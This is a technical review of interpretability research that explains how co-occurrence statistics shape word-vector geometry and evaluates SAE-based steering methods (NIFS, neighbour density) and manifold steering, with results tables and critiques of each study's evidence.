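Word2vec's vectors are very different from the best low-dimensional fit to the PMI values. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Word2vec vectors scored 68.0%, while vectors from a direct fit to the PMI table scored 8.4%. PMI goes to minus infinity for pairs that almost never occur together, so the direct fit uses too much of its capacity on them.

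Karkada and colleagues simplified word2vec's objective just enough to solve it exactly. In its basic form, the table that their version fits has the entries

M = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

for words i and j. This is close to PMI when a pair occurs about as often as chance predicts, but it always stays between −2 and 2. Fitting this table directly scored 66.3% on the analogies, almost as much as word2vec itself.

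The exact solution also shows that the model learns the table's main directions of variation one after another, starting with the strongest. A direction with strength λ and a tiny initial variance s² takes a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²) to emerge, so doubling its strength roughly halves that time. A model with room for only 200 directions learns the 200 strongest.

When word2vec is trained on Wikipedia, the strongest directions in its vectors correspond to topics. The words nearest the first direction were names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", which suggests biography. The second direction was nearest to words like "government" and "council", and the third to "adjacent", "located" and "built". The hundredth had no evident theme. The model therefore learns which words belong to the same subject, the broadest kind of relatedness, before it learns finer distinctions, and a small model may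 never learn the finer ones.

These results are for a model that uses one vector for each word, both as a word and as a context. Nobody has solved a full language model this way. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) comes closer by treating a simplified next-word predictor as a two-layer linear network. The network's strongest directions also emerge along curves that one can calculate in advance.

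### Closeness that survives the removal of direct evidence

Some concepts form curves rather than clusters, and the same statistics can explain their shape. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. By this measure, January is about as strongly associated with February as June is with July. In a 12-by-12 table of these values with this property, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, and the main directions of variation are always waves.

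The month at position t, counting from 0 to 11, then has the coordinates

a₁cos(2πt/12), a₁sin(2πt/12), a₂cos(4πt/12), a₂sin(4πt/12), …

The first two coordinates trace a circle. On that circle alone, neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87 and months half a year apart have a cosine of −1. The later coordinates repeat two, three or more times a year and add ripples. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the theory gives the size of each wave as well:

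aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve instead of a circle. The predicted shapes matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

The most important experiment for anyone who wants to separate two concepts is by Karkada and colleagues. They removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia statistics and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words from what remained. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The analysis left out "May" because the word has other uses.) The rest of the vocabulary supplied the missing information, since "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August.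 A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

The paper proves that this robustness is expected when a hidden variable, such as the time of year, affects many words at once. Deleting a few entries barely changes a pattern that thousands of others share. By the same reasoning, if a developer removed every sentence that mentions both fear and anxiety from the training text, the two concepts would probably still be close together.

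### When there are more concepts than dimensions

Word2vec compresses a table of word co-occurrence counts, but a large model also has to represent many concepts at once in a single activation. When there are more concepts than dimensions, which is called superposition, each active concept slightly changes the readings for others. In that case, whether training places related concepts close together depends on whether this interference is harmful.

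*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this question in tiny networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Most of its experiments used features that were equally common, equally important and independent of each other. Interference between such features is pure noise, and training spreads their directions apart. For example, five features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. Networks like these don't form clusters of related features because their features are all independent.

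A shorter part of the paper covers features that were always active together, in pairs or larger sets. With two pairs in two dimensions, the partners ended up perpendicular. Three pairs don't fit that way, so training arranged them in a hexagon with partners side by side. When the features were active more often, partners a and b merged into the single direction (a + b)/√2, and the network no longer represented the difference between them. Features that were never active together ended up pointing in opposite directions. Training therefore made concepts that occur together perpendicular where possible, and placed them close together only when there was too little room.

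Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated this kind of experiment with the correlations of real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained a network to compress these lists and rebuild them. If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the word's direction, the network's reconstruction is

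f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum in the middle is the interference. Suppose that "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.7, a dot product of 0.5 with "December", and a bias of −0.2. When both words are present, the reconstruction of "Christmas" is 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1, which is correct. When "Christmas" appears alone, its reconstruction is only 0.5, and when "December" appears alone, the reconstruction of "Christmas" is 0.3 instead of 0. If the two words usually appear together, the gain in accuracy when both are present outweighs these errors. Prieto and colleagues call such interference constructive.

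Constructive interference also lets a network use smaller weights. A network that gives each feature its own direction of length 1 and filters out the noise needs a total squared weight of about one per feature, or 10,000 for the words in this experiment. A network that projects everything onto the 200 strongest directions of variation needs only 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection. In the experiment, words formed clear semantic clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

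This largely reconciles the two papers. The toy features used in 2022 had too little shared structure for a few directions to capture most of the variation, while real text has a lot. Both kinds of network separate their features when they have enough dimensions. As Prieto and colleagues widened their network, the months became perpendicular, though Roman numerals still lay in an ordered pattern. Clustering may therefore depend on how many features a model has to fit into its dimensions and how common the concepts are. Larger language models won't necessarily keep related concepts further apart, since they probably represent more concepts too.

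The words connected with the Beatles are the most troubling case for interventions. The network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when given that word alone, but in real passages it captured more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. The network thus reconstructs "Beatles" partly from related words, such as the band members' surnames. Because this overlap is part of how the network represents "Beatles", removing the surnames' directions would presumably damage that representation as well.

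### Similar, or merely related?

All of these mechanisms rely on shared contexts. Synonyms share contexts, but so do opposites, words from the same topic, and words for wholes and their parts. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) is a test designed to separate similarity, which connects a car with a bike, from association or relatedness, which connects a car with petrol. Five hundred English speakers rated pairs of words for similarity only, after instructions explained that "car" and "tyre" are related but represent entirely different types of thing.

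Each pair also has an association score from an earlier experiment, in which people saw one word and wrote down the first related word that came to mind. The copy of the data hosted by Hugging Face includes these pairs, with both scores on scales that run to 10:

| Pair | Similarity | Association |
|---|---|---|
| hard, difficult | 8.77 | 5.94 |
| hard, easy | 0.95 | 5.82 |
| old, new | 1.58 | 7.25 |
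| afraid, anxious | 5.07 | 0.14 |

"Difficult" and "easy" are almost equally strongly associated with "hard", though "difficult" is its synonym and "easy" its antonym. A method that records only association can't distinguish the two. In 2014, models' cosine similarities correlated with people's similarity ratings at between 0.098 and 0.414, while individual raters correlated with each other at 0.67 on average. Every model that Hill and colleagues tested on the 333 most strongly associated pairs did worse on those pairs than on the full set. Later models score higher, but the cause of the difficulty remains.

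Vectors did somewhat better when training used grammatical relations, such as which verb a noun is the object of, instead of all nearby words. Results also depend on the test. Raters for WordSim-353, an older and very popular test, were told to count antonyms as similar, and they gave "coffee" and "cup" a higher score than "car" and "train". A model can do well on such a test without separating similarity from association.

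A concept's neighbours are therefore a poor guide to what a developer would want to change along with it. Suppressing everything near "hard" would affect "easy" as well as "difficult", even if the developer only wanted to suppress words for difficulty. Similarly, texts about lying contain many words about honesty, so an intervention on the whole region around deception might weaken the model's representations of both deception and honesty.

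However, opposites don't always look close. The emotion vectors for joy and sadness had a negative cosine because the researchers had subtracted the average emotion. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The large shared part reflects the contexts that the two concepts have in common, and the small remainder distinguishes them.

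That remainder can be easy to overlook. Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, found that word vectors contain the information needed to separate synonyms from antonyms, although cosine similarity alone doesn't show it. They extracted it by training a simple map on a small set of labelled pairs. In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah writes that nearby points on a curve like the circle of months are almost parallel, yet the model may have to distinguish them, so small components that look like noise may be essential. A precise intervention on one of two neighbours would have to change those small components and leave the large shared part unchanged.

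### What the statistics can't predict

The theory uses only word co-occurrence counts to predict which words should lie close together, what shape the months and years should form, and which distinctions a small model should miss. But the proofs cover fixed word vectors, and a language model changes its representations as it processes text. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer, which the theory can't explain. The theory also explains little so far about hierarchies of concepts, and it doesn't directly apply to a disposition such as deceptiveness, which isn't a word whose neighbours can be counted.

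The counts also don't determine what later layers do with a representation. Karkada and colleagues suggest that one line of research should predict the geometry and a separate one should explain how the model computes with it.

Sometimes training places related concepts together because that arrangement helps the network solve its task. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to output the direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still arranged them as a map, because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to solve the task. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions in the network's representations that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

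In that network, the representations of nearby cities are close together because later layers use the cities' positions. Two emotions might be close together in a language model because they appear in similar contexts, because the model computes with a quantity they have in common, or for both reasons. A high cosine similarity between them is consistent with all three possibilities.

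## Do a feature's neighbours help to steer a model?

Researchers can make use of two directions being close without knowing why they are close. Two methods from 2026 do this with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS) uses a feature's neighbours to choose which features go into a steering vector. The other uses neighbour density, a measure of how crowded the space around a feature is, to estimate how strong the steering must be.

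### Why a ranked list can miss useful features

To steer a model with SAE features, researchers often start from two sets of texts, such as polite and toxic versions of the same sentences. They measure how strongly each feature responds to each set, turn the measurements into a score, and keep the k features with the highest scores. The steering vector is a weighted sum of the decoder directions:

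v = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here i indexes the chosen features that are more active on the desired texts, and j indexes those more active on the other texts. Each decoder direction d has a weight z, which is the feature's average strength.

Liu and colleagues applied NIFS to four existing scores. Diffmean compares a feature's average strength on the two sets, SAIF compares how often it is active, and STA requires a large difference in both. SpARE measures how much information the feature's activity carries about the model's behaviour.

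All four scores rate each feature separately. Feature splitting can divide a concept among several similar features, and one can get a high score while a second gets a low one, perhaps only because the example texts rarely activate the second one.

When Liu and colleagues raised k from 100 to 1,500, steering success first rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. They also fixed k at 100, kept the top 50 features, and drew the other 50 at random from roughly the next hundred in the ranking. Some of the 32 random sets beat the original top 100, but measured success rates vary by a point or more between runs, so a few sets would probably have done so by chance. A comparison with linear probes trained on the same activations gives stronger evidence. The cosine between a feature and the probe's direction fell steeply down the ranking, but a few low-ranked features were still well aligned with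 the probe.

### The algorithm

NIFS keeps the original ranking and changes how the k features are drawn from it:

1. Form a pool of the 2k highest-ranked features.
2. Go through the pool from the top and put each feature in a core set.
3. For each core feature, find its b nearest neighbours within the pool, by the cosine between decoder directions, and put them in a neighbour set.
4. Stop when the two sets together contain k features.
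5. Multiply the strength of each neighbour by its highest cosine with any core feature.

With k = 100 and b = 3, the result is 25 core features and 75 neighbours if none of the sets overlap. Neighbours can therefore replace most of the original top 100 features, which is a bigger change than adding a few missing ones.

The neighbours aren't very close to the core feature, either. On Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine between a core feature and its neighbours was above 0.24, and the published examples range from 0.18 to 0.54. If a neighbour has a cosine of 0.25 with the core, 97% of its length is perpendicular to the core, and step 5 reduces the neighbour to a quarter of its usual strength. So the neighbours mostly add new directions to the steering vector, at low strength, and do little to reinforce the core.

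### How much the neighbours help

Liu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks. For detoxification, the success rate is the share of outputs that the Perspective API, an automatic classifier, labels non-toxic. For sentiment, another language model rated how positive the outputs were. The table gives success before and after NIFS. It also includes two directions that don't use an SAE: CAA, which is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of texts, and the direction of a linear probe.

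| Method | Detoxification, Llama | Detoxification, Gemma | Sentiment, Llama | Sentiment, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.79 | 62.54 | 38.16 | 38.53 |
| CAA | 67.94 | 70.78 | 44.95 | 42.48 |
| Probe | 71.40 | 63.49 | 47.56 | 44.79 |
| Diffmean | 80.80 → 85.30 | 73.77 → 73.79 | 59.67 → 62.69 | 46.86 → 47.47 |
| SAIF | 73.10 → 74.63 | 72.86 → 73.32 | 47.42 → 48.72 | 47.60 → 48.39 |
| STA | 72.27 → 74.48 | 73.66 → 74.36 | 45.11 → 47.26 | 49.97 → 50.54 |
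| SpARE | 76.55 → 77.83 | 71.27 → 75.48 | 65.63 → 66.94 | 44.36 → 46.35 |

The third task was to make the model answer from a supplied passage that contradicts what it learned in training. With that task included, success rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and score, with a median gain of about 1.2 points. Seventeen of the gains were significant at the lenient threshold of 0.1, but it is more convincing that all 24 results improved. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because NIFS has an extra setting, the number of neighbours, which Liu and colleagues chose separately for each task by validation performance. The choice of score matters far more than the neighbours do. On the sentiment task with Llama, STA and SpARE are 20 points apart.

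The largest gain, from 80.80 to 85.30 for Diffmean on Llama, is also the least trustworthy. At larger values of k, Llama stops producing meaningful output, and Diffmean's scores on this task climb abnormally high because meaningless text counts as non-toxic. Liu and colleagues kept k at 100 in this one case to avoid that. With Diffmean on Gemma, NIFS added 0.02 points.

The best evidence that closeness itself matters comes from an ablation in which Liu and colleagues replaced the neighbours with random features from the pool. On Gemma detoxification, this lowered success by 2.0 to 6.1 points, depending on the score. The direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is uncertain, because the baselines in this experiment don't match the main results (68.57 for Diffmean instead of 73.77) and a second ablation labelled as Gemma largely repeats the Llama figures. On the larger Gemma-3-12B,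 NIFS improved 11 of 12 results, though the four for detoxification improved by less than a point each.

Liu and colleagues list the neighbours of five features that Diffmean selected for detoxification, with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. The list gives little support to the idea that NIFS works by reuniting the pieces of split concepts. A feature for strong frustration or anger has sensible neighbours, such as one for profanity, with cosines of about 0.2. But a feature for differing perspectives in relationships has neighbours for women's health at work (0.54) and programming errors (0.44). NIFS weights neighbours by cosine, so these apparently irrelevant features get more than twice the weight of the sensible ones. Ten pairs are a small sample, though, and labels are an imperfect guide to what a feature does when amplified. *Does higher interpretability imply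 better utility?* (2025) makes the related point that interpretable features aren't all equally effective for steering.

Liu and colleagues measured only one side effect, fluency, which they scored using short sequences of words. NIFS changed the score by less than 0.1, but they didn't measure it for the task with contradictory passages. They also didn't check whether a detoxified model can still describe an angry character, or whether a model steered towards positive reviews still gets the facts of a film right. A narrow target would be a harder test, because non-toxicity and positive sentiment are broad targets whose neighbours may well be part of what one wants to change.

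### Predicting how hard one has to push

Features differ in how much steering they need, and finding the right strength usually takes many trial runs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it from the SAE's weights alone. They defined a feature's neighbour density as the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

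They defined a feature's cost as the smallest strength that raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts:

α*(f) = min{α : B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

B is the refusal rate, and the steering strengths were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. The features tested were active more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and in most cases those that barely changed the model's output were discarded. The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and the amount of steering needed, first among the features that reached the threshold and then among all features. A negative correlation means that features with denser neighbourhoods tend to need less steering.

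| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | Correlation among these | Correlation among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | −0.394 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
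| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 of 113 | about 0.01 | 0.275 |

The last column is more relevant in practice, because someone choosing a feature doesn't know in advance whether it will respond at all. For layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the correlation in that column is less than half of that in the other column. The result for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 holds up well in both.

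On Llama the relation is weaker, and the cosine to the nearest neighbour did slightly better at layer 15 (−0.266). On Qwen, density did not predict how the responsive features ranked. Across the full sample the sign was reversed, and the features that never reached the threshold tended to be the crowded ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the Qwen SAE's training made its decoder directions more uniform. But the Llama SAE was trained with a method from the same family, and its correlation kept the expected sign.

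Even where the ranking works, it doesn't show what strength to use. When Khan and colleagues tried to predict the logarithm of the cost for held-out features, the R² was between −0.005 and 0.068 in the four Gemma conditions with few unresponsive features. An R² of zero is no better than always guessing the average. This is partly because the grid was coarse, and 87 of the 88 responsive features in the first row of the table had a cost of 2, 3 or 5. The predictions were better at separating easy features, with a cost of at most 3, from hard ones. Given one of each, the predictions would correctly identify the easy one between 61% and 82% of the time, depending on the condition. Neighbour density may therefore help to decide which features to try first, but one would still need trials to find the right strength.

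Khan and colleagues also measured refusal roughly, counting a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". When they compared this with an independent judge on 160 replies, the phrases caught only 57.5% of the refusals, with one false alarm. They argue that the missed refusals add noise, so the true correlation is probably stronger. That follows only if the misses are equally common for crowded and isolated features. If crowded features tend to produce the stock phrases and isolated ones tend to produce politer refusals, phrase matching would make steering with crowded features look more efficient than it is.

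### Why might crowded features be cheap?

Khan and colleagues propose that steering a crowded feature also moves its neighbours. If many of those neighbours also promote refusal, they add to the effect, so a smaller push is enough.

In their one test of this, they averaged the decoder directions of the selected features to get what they called the refusal direction, then measured how well each feature's neighbours aligned with it. Features with better-aligned neighbours were easier to steer (the rank correlation between alignment and steering difficulty was −0.450 among 73 features). The average alignment was 0.129 for the neighbours of easy features and 0.038 for those of hard ones.

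This fits the explanation, but the test is partly circular. If many of the selected features lie in one crowded region, their average points towards that region, so the neighbours of any feature there will align with that average. The alignment would then be another measure of crowding. Computing the refusal direction from the model's activations on refused and answered requests would have avoided this.

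There is a more basic difficulty. The later layers of the model receive the altered activation and know nothing of the SAE. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a useful approximation for small pushes. If φⱼ(h) is the strength of feature j at a later layer, then steering with feature f changes it by about

α ∇φⱼ(h)·d_f

The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) measures how sensitive the later feature is to each direction in the activation. The steered feature's neighbours in the dictionary don't appear in the formula, so they can matter only as signs of which directions the later layers are sensitive to.

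When Khan and colleagues switched to a dictionary four times as large for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average neighbour density rose from 0.194 to 0.323, but the average cost stayed at 3.39. They conclude that cost depends on relative crowding. Another reading is that an SAE places many features where activations vary a lot, and later layers respond strongly to such changes. If so, crowding would predict low cost without causing it.

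### Cheap and precise are different things

Being able to steer a feature with a weak push clearly helps precision in one way, because strong pushes damage a model's text in general. Khan and colleagues found around a quarter of the steered outputs at layer 20 too degenerate to use. But if a weak push is enough for a crowded feature because the push spreads to related directions, that spread could also make the intervention less precise.

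Whether it does depends on what the neighbours do. Suppose that a push of strength 1 produces one unit of refusal directly, another s units through overlapping directions that also promote refusal, and u units of unwanted change through the rest. Reaching 12 units of refusal then takes a strength of 12/(1 + s) and causes 12u/(1 + s) units of unwanted change. With some invented values:

| Feature | s | u | Strength needed | Unwanted change |
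|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Crowded, mixed neighbours | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Crowded, mostly helpful neighbours | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The crowded feature with mixed neighbours needs half as much steering as the isolated one but does twice the damage. If nearly all the neighbours contribute to the target, the crowded feature needs less steering and is also more precise. So a developer can't use neighbour density to tell which of two features is more selective, because density is a count of neighbours regardless of what they do.

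Even a neighbour that helps a model refuse dangerous requests can be a problem, because it may also make the model refuse harmless ones, such as the request for a prop knife in Goyal and Daumé's example. Khan and colleagues left all off-target effects to future work, where they propose to measure them with GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. These benchmarks would reveal general damage but not excessive refusal. A better test of the trade-off would steer each feature until refusals of harmful requests rose by the same 10 points, then check whether crowded features caused more refusals of harmless requests.

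Two results suggest that steering has side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, by O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, reports a "fundamental tension" in amplifying features for refusal. Duan summarises the result as better safety behaviour but weaker unrelated capabilities. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) steered a model that writes radiology reports and scored wanted and unwanted changes separately. Steering caused more unwanted changes than wanted ones. Neither result shows that crowding caused the side effects.

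Duan's experiments come closer to answering that question. Duan pushed 300 features in each of four models, all with strength 1, and counted how many features at a later layer changed by more than 0.05. In GPT-2-small, pushing more crowded features tended to change more later features (rank correlation 0.466). In Pythia-70M, more crowded features had less consistent effects from one context to the next (−0.360), but crowding did not help predict how many later features would change. It predicted little about that number in Gemma-2-2B either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was how strongly the feature's direction would affect the next-word scores if it passed straight to the output.

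Steering every feature at the same strength can't distinguish features that are easy to steer from those that are imprecise, because an easily steered feature has larger effects at strength 1, including the wanted ones. Duan therefore also divided the number of disturbed features by the overall change in the model's output. Among GPT-2 features not used to fit the predictor, those predicted from their geometry to be clean disturbed 13% fewer later features per unit of output change than those predicted to be messy. The difference isn't statistically significant after the stricter of Duan's two corrections for multiple tests. The experiment also had no target behaviour, so the overall change in output includes both wanted and unwanted changes.

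So each half of the trade-off has some support, but in different models. The link between density and a low penalty for steering was strongest in Gemma, while the link between crowding and wide disturbance was strongest in GPT-2. Both studies used versions of Gemma-2-2B, though at different layers, and the evidence for disturbance in that model was weak.

### Do simpler directions work better?

Selecting SAE features carefully is useful only if they are worth steering with, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments they usually were. On detoxification, all the SAE methods beat both CAA and the probe, even without NIFS, but results on other tasks were more mixed. On Llama sentiment, the plain probe beat SAIF and STA before NIFS was applied. On Gemma's task with contradictory passages, CAA scored 60.34, slightly above the best NIFS result of 60.09. The paper's description of its settings mentions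 tuning the number of features and neighbours, but not a comparable search for the best strength of CAA or the probe.

The methods are also closely related. Weighting every SAE feature by the difference in its average strength between the two sets of texts, and adding the results, would give the SAE's reconstruction of the CAA vector. Diffmean keeps only some of those features. On this view, the SAE filters a supervised direction, and NIFS adjusts the filter.

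Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about SAEs. AxBench is a benchmark that compares ways of making Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B bring a given concept into their answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

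score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Prompting did best, followed by finetuning, and SAE features did worse than simple baselines.

Part of the explanation is the choice of features. AxBench chose them by automatic labels, which describe the texts that activate a feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, report that selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as good, enough to match existing supervised methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several of the sites, the selected features steered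 Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, though prompting remained better.

These gains came without using neighbours, and they look larger than the point or two that NIFS typically adds, though the benchmarks aren't comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, while selecting features by their effect on the output does not. Needing labels removes much of the original appeal of SAEs, which is that they find concepts without them. With labelled examples, one can compute a difference between averages directly.

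AxBench doesn't show which method is most precise. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model, and the benchmark's scores for fluency and instruction-following would reflect that damage only when it made the scored answer worse. A method that introduced baseball by pushing the model towards sport in general would score no lower for it, as long as the answer mentioned baseball and stayed on task.

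## Does steering along a curved path work better than a straight push?

Steering with a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount in the same direction. This makes sense for something a text can have more or less of, such as toxicity, but less so for the days of the week, which lie roughly on a circle in the activations of language models. The vector that leads from Monday to Tuesday points the wrong way for getting from Thursday to Friday.

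Researchers call a curve or curved surface of this kind a manifold, and in 2026 several groups tried steering along manifolds instead of cutting across them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) suggest that linear steering has off-target effects because it ignores the curvature. If they are right, following the manifold would make steering more precise.

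### Why a straight line misses the circle

The days form a circle for the same reason as the months. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that neighbouring days occur together more often in text.

Put the twelve months on a circle of radius 1. January and May are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.25, 0.43), which is only 0.5 from the centre, while the model's own activations for months all lie at about 1. For two points separated by an angle θ, the midpoint lies at radius cos(θ/2). For the seven weekdays this gives:

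| Days apart | Angle | Radius at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 103° | 0.62 |
| 3 | 154° | 0.22 |

Halfway from Monday to Thursday, all seven days are between 0.81 and 1.22 away, so the activation barely favours any of them.

Reusing a vector elsewhere on the circle is worse. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives a point at radius 1.76, turned slightly back towards Wednesday. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) describes such concepts as linearly identifiable but not linearly traversable, meaning that a probe can tell the days apart but no single vector leads from each day to the next.

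*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found in seven language models that probes work about as well on an activation's direction alone as on the whole activation, and get almost no information from its length alone. But keeping the length constant while steering does little to bring a straight push back to the circle, because the circle is a small part of an activation with a large shared offset. If the circle has radius 1 and the offset has length 10 and is perpendicular to it, restoring the January–May midpoint to its normal total length raises its radius on the circle only from 0.5 to 0.502.

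### Fitting a curve and following it

Wurgaft and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Their weekday experiment used 49 questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", covering seven starting days and seven increments. They recorded the residual stream at layer 28 for the last token, reduced it to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis, and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. They then drew a cubic spline through the seven averages, forming a smooth, closed curve that passes exactly through each one.

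They also fitted a curve to the model's answers. Each answer is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. They averaged these lists by correct answer, took the square root of each probability, and again fitted a spline. After the square root, ordinary distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The answers also form a circle, because most of the probability not on the correct day is on the days next to it.

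To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points on a path between the two averages, h₀ and h₁. The straight path is

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

with t running from 0 to 1. The curved path interpolates between positions on the curve, u₀ and u₁, and a function s turns each position back into an activation:

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

On the curved path, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of some straight paths, tokens that weren't days received more probability than any single day.

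Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural an answer p is by its distance, −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), from the nearest point q on the answer curve. They summed this distance over the 50 points. The table gives these totals for four tasks. It also shows how well two kinds of distance between activations correlate with distance along the answer curve.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Unnaturalness, curved steering | Unnaturalness, straight steering |
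|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along a straight path produces answers that are on average 2.8 times as unnatural as those from a curved path, but how much this matters depends on the task. For weekdays, the straight path's unnaturalness averages 0.019 per point over 50 points, which means that its answers overlap 98% with natural ones on average. For ages, the overlap is about 76% on the straight path and 90% on the curved one.

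Part of this advantage follows from the construction, because the curve passes through the model's average activation for Tuesday, and a model given that activation will answer "Tuesday". Wurgaft and colleagues found more convincing evidence by working backwards from the answers. They chose a path along the answer curve and had an optimiser search for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The optimiser had no information about the activation curve, but its paths bent towards that curve. For weekdays, the activation curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the optimised path, compared with 42% for the straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 47% compared with 24%.

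### Moving along one dimension and not another

The experiment most relevant to precision uses a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary nouns to the positions of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a 2,048-word random walk over them. The model learned from the prompt alone which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a bent sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted sheet moved the predicted position vertically with little horizontal change, and steering along the other moved it horizontally with little vertical change. Steering in a straight line made the predicted position jump between the endpoints.

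*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a similar case, in which a model predicts values from a normal distribution. The goal is to move the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. A straight push towards the activations for a mean of 700 brings the mean to 500 but also makes the distribution much wider. Following the curve keeps the width nearly unchanged. In this case, curvature therefore explains the off-target change in width.

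Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve of car positions moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight path produced blurred frames and then a sudden jump. The frames are good evidence that the curved path works better, but the reported correlation of 0.99 between the activation and behaviour curves is not, because "behaviour" in this experiment is calculated from an activation's distance to points on the activation curve.

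### Is it the curve that helps?

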